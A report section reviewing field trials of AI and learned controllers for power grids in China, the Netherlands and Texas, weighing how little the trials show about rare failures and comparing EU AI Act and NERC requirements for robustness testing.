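| System | Authority | Reported trial | Rare event met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage and line-flow controllers, East China | Unclear | About 3,000 test snapshots for voltage, 17,000 for line flow | None reported |
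| Restoration system, Shenzhen | Switches to backup supply by itself | A simulated fault | None in service |
| Qihang, Jiaxing | Advises a dispatcher | One fault described | Aftermath of a typhoon |
| GridOptions, Netherlands | Advises operators | Deployed, duration not given | None reported |
| Sandia's voltage controller, Texas | Adjusts equipment by itself | One day on, one day off | None reported |

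#### China

Grid Mind, a learned voltage controller, came from the US research arm of State Grid, China's largest grid company. In *Grid Mind*, Shi and Wang (2019) planned to use it at first as an assistant that would suggest an action and predict the result. A supervisor would verify the action before anyone implemented it. They tested it on simulated grids of 14 and 200 buses, mostly with random changes in load. In *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation*, Diao, Shi and colleagues (2020), several of whom worked for Jiangsu Electric Power Company, described a prototype for that company's control centre.

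*Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025) gives more detailed figures from a provincial control centre in East China. The researchers collected about 9,000 snapshots of the grid at five-minute intervals and trained a voltage controller on 6,000 of them. On the rest, it corrected every voltage violation in at most two attempts. A second version also reduced transmission losses by about 1% on average. For a line-flow controller, the researchers used 51,891 snapshots from January to July 2020, a third of them for testing. It kept five important transmission corridors below 90% of their limits while changing generator output by no more than 5%.

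These results come from real grid states, which most research on learned controllers lacks, but they are weak evidence about rare failures. Three thousand snapshots taken five minutes apart cover about ten days. If the snapshots were independent, finding no failures would show that the voltage controller fails in less than one snapshot in 1,000, or less than about once every three and a half days. Consecutive snapshots are nearly identical, so the real bound is weaker. The training procedure also abandoned any snapshot for which the power flow did not converge, and those may have included the most stressed states.

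It is unclear whether the controllers ever acted on the real grid. The paper describes tests in a "live operational environment", with the learned actions added to those of the existing automatic control. But its procedure uses a power-flow program to calculate the effect of each action. If nobody sent the commands to real generators, the tests were a form of shadow operation.

The restoration system in Shenzhen had more authority. China Daily (2025) reported in March that it detected a simulated fault at a 110-kilovolt substation and restored power in 17 seconds, 95% faster than manual operation, which implies nearly six minutes by hand. The figure comes from the local power company, and a fault that engineers prepared in advance is easier to handle than one that occurs at an unexpected place and time.

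The only rare event in the table was a typhoon that reached Zhejiang province at about 4:30 am on 30 July 2025. China Daily (2025) reported in December that a dispatcher in the city of Jiaxing handled a tripping fault at 8:19 that morning with the help of an AI adviser called Qihang. The account shows that the adviser was usable on the morning of a typhoon, but not that the dispatcher would have done worse without it. One success also gives no useful estimate of how often the adviser would be wrong in a storm.

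Elsewhere in Zhejiang, the provincial power company was piloting a reinforcement-learning dispatch system in Xinchang County as of June 2026, according to Xinhua Silk Road's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026). Gao Hongchao, who works on a national research project on virtual power plants, told Dialogue Earth that AI in Chinese dispatch mostly assists human decisions because the law does not settle who is responsible for AI errors.

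#### Europe

TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, has an advisory tool called GridOptions in its control room. The tool is a conventional optimiser with no learned controller. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe in *GridOptions Tool* how it calculates the effect of every permitted layout of nine 110-kilovolt substations, then uses a multi-objective quality-diversity method to select 20 to 30 plans for the next day.

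Simple plans can reportedly often reduce the load on congested lines by 10–20%. An improvement on the plans operators usually consider is also reported, but without figures. In the first deployment, operators received a fixed shortlist of plans, because new ones every day would have taken too long to calculate and too much effort to understand. A fixed list is also easier to stress test, since a tester can check every plan against many outages in advance.

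In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested the tool with all eight senior operators who use it. Every operator completed the tasks, some with help, and the average trust score was 69 out of 100. The scores for usability (92) and workload (zero) came from only three operators, two of whom the researchers had picked for their excellent results in the first round.

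The test included no case in which the tool gave poor advice, as the researchers acknowledge. Such cases matter most for safety, because operators can protect the grid from a bad recommendation only if they recognise it. A tester could use an adversary to find scenarios in which the tool recommends something harmful, mix them with ordinary ones, and count how often operators accept the harmful advice.

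RTE has promoted learned topology control more than any other operator. At a 2021 event that van der Sar and colleagues cite, it presented its competition as a step towards a digital assistant for control centres, but it does not appear to have published a control-room trial of a learned controller. *Graph Neural Networks for Grid Control* describes a German project that plans to test a learned topology adviser on real grids and aims to bring it into control rooms later.

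Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) reviewed topology tools worldwide. It counted 13 transmission operators where such tools were "partially developed and operational", but found them limited to test environments or a small supporting role in control rooms. NESO also found that only a handful of operators had begun to implement machine learning.

#### Texas

Sandia's controller is the only one in the table with a reported comparison on operating equipment. After the laboratory tests, the team ran it at a wind research site and on a university microgrid, both in Lubbock, Texas. They compared a full day with the controller to one without it. Voltage at the site is usually about 5% above normal, and the controller brought it closer to the target.

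Two days are too few to separate the controller's effect from differences in weather and demand. Running the controller on randomly chosen days over several weeks would solve this problem, but those weeks would probably not include a major disturbance.

#### Who measured the results

The performance figures in these trials all come from the developers, the companies that run the systems, or news reports based on their accounts. NESO's review is more independent, but it surveys how far the tools have developed and does not measure how often they fail. In an independent test, the developer would give a laboratory a frozen version of the controller, and the laboratory would choose the scenarios without telling the developer. TAIGR and Mjölnir could both provide such a test if vendors take part and agree to publication.

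### What the rules ask for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and their developers must take suitable measures against inputs designed to mislead them. The Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the operation of the electricity supply. A controller that sheds load in an emergency probably qualifies, but one that switches lines to save money might not, even though its mistakes could overload a line.

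Article 9 of the Act requires developers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand, but the Act sets no maximum failure rate and lets developers choose thresholds suited to the system's purpose. A developer could meet this requirement with random tests alone. In one attempt to make Article 15 more specific, Tjhay and colleagues propose measures of robustness and resilience.

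The EU's Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review gives both new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It would help a developer state and check properties like those Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis checked, such as "no input change of up to 10% alters this classification". It doesn't prescribe how large a change the network must withstand.

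In North America, NERC's reliability standards require the grid to stay within limits after specified contingencies, whether a person or a program chose the actions. These standards apply to the grid as a whole, and a learned controller would have to help meet them. According to Huffman, NERC is also among the organisations helping to shape TAIGR's tests. But neither NERC's standards nor the European rules appear to require an adversarial search or set a maximum failure rate for learned controllers.
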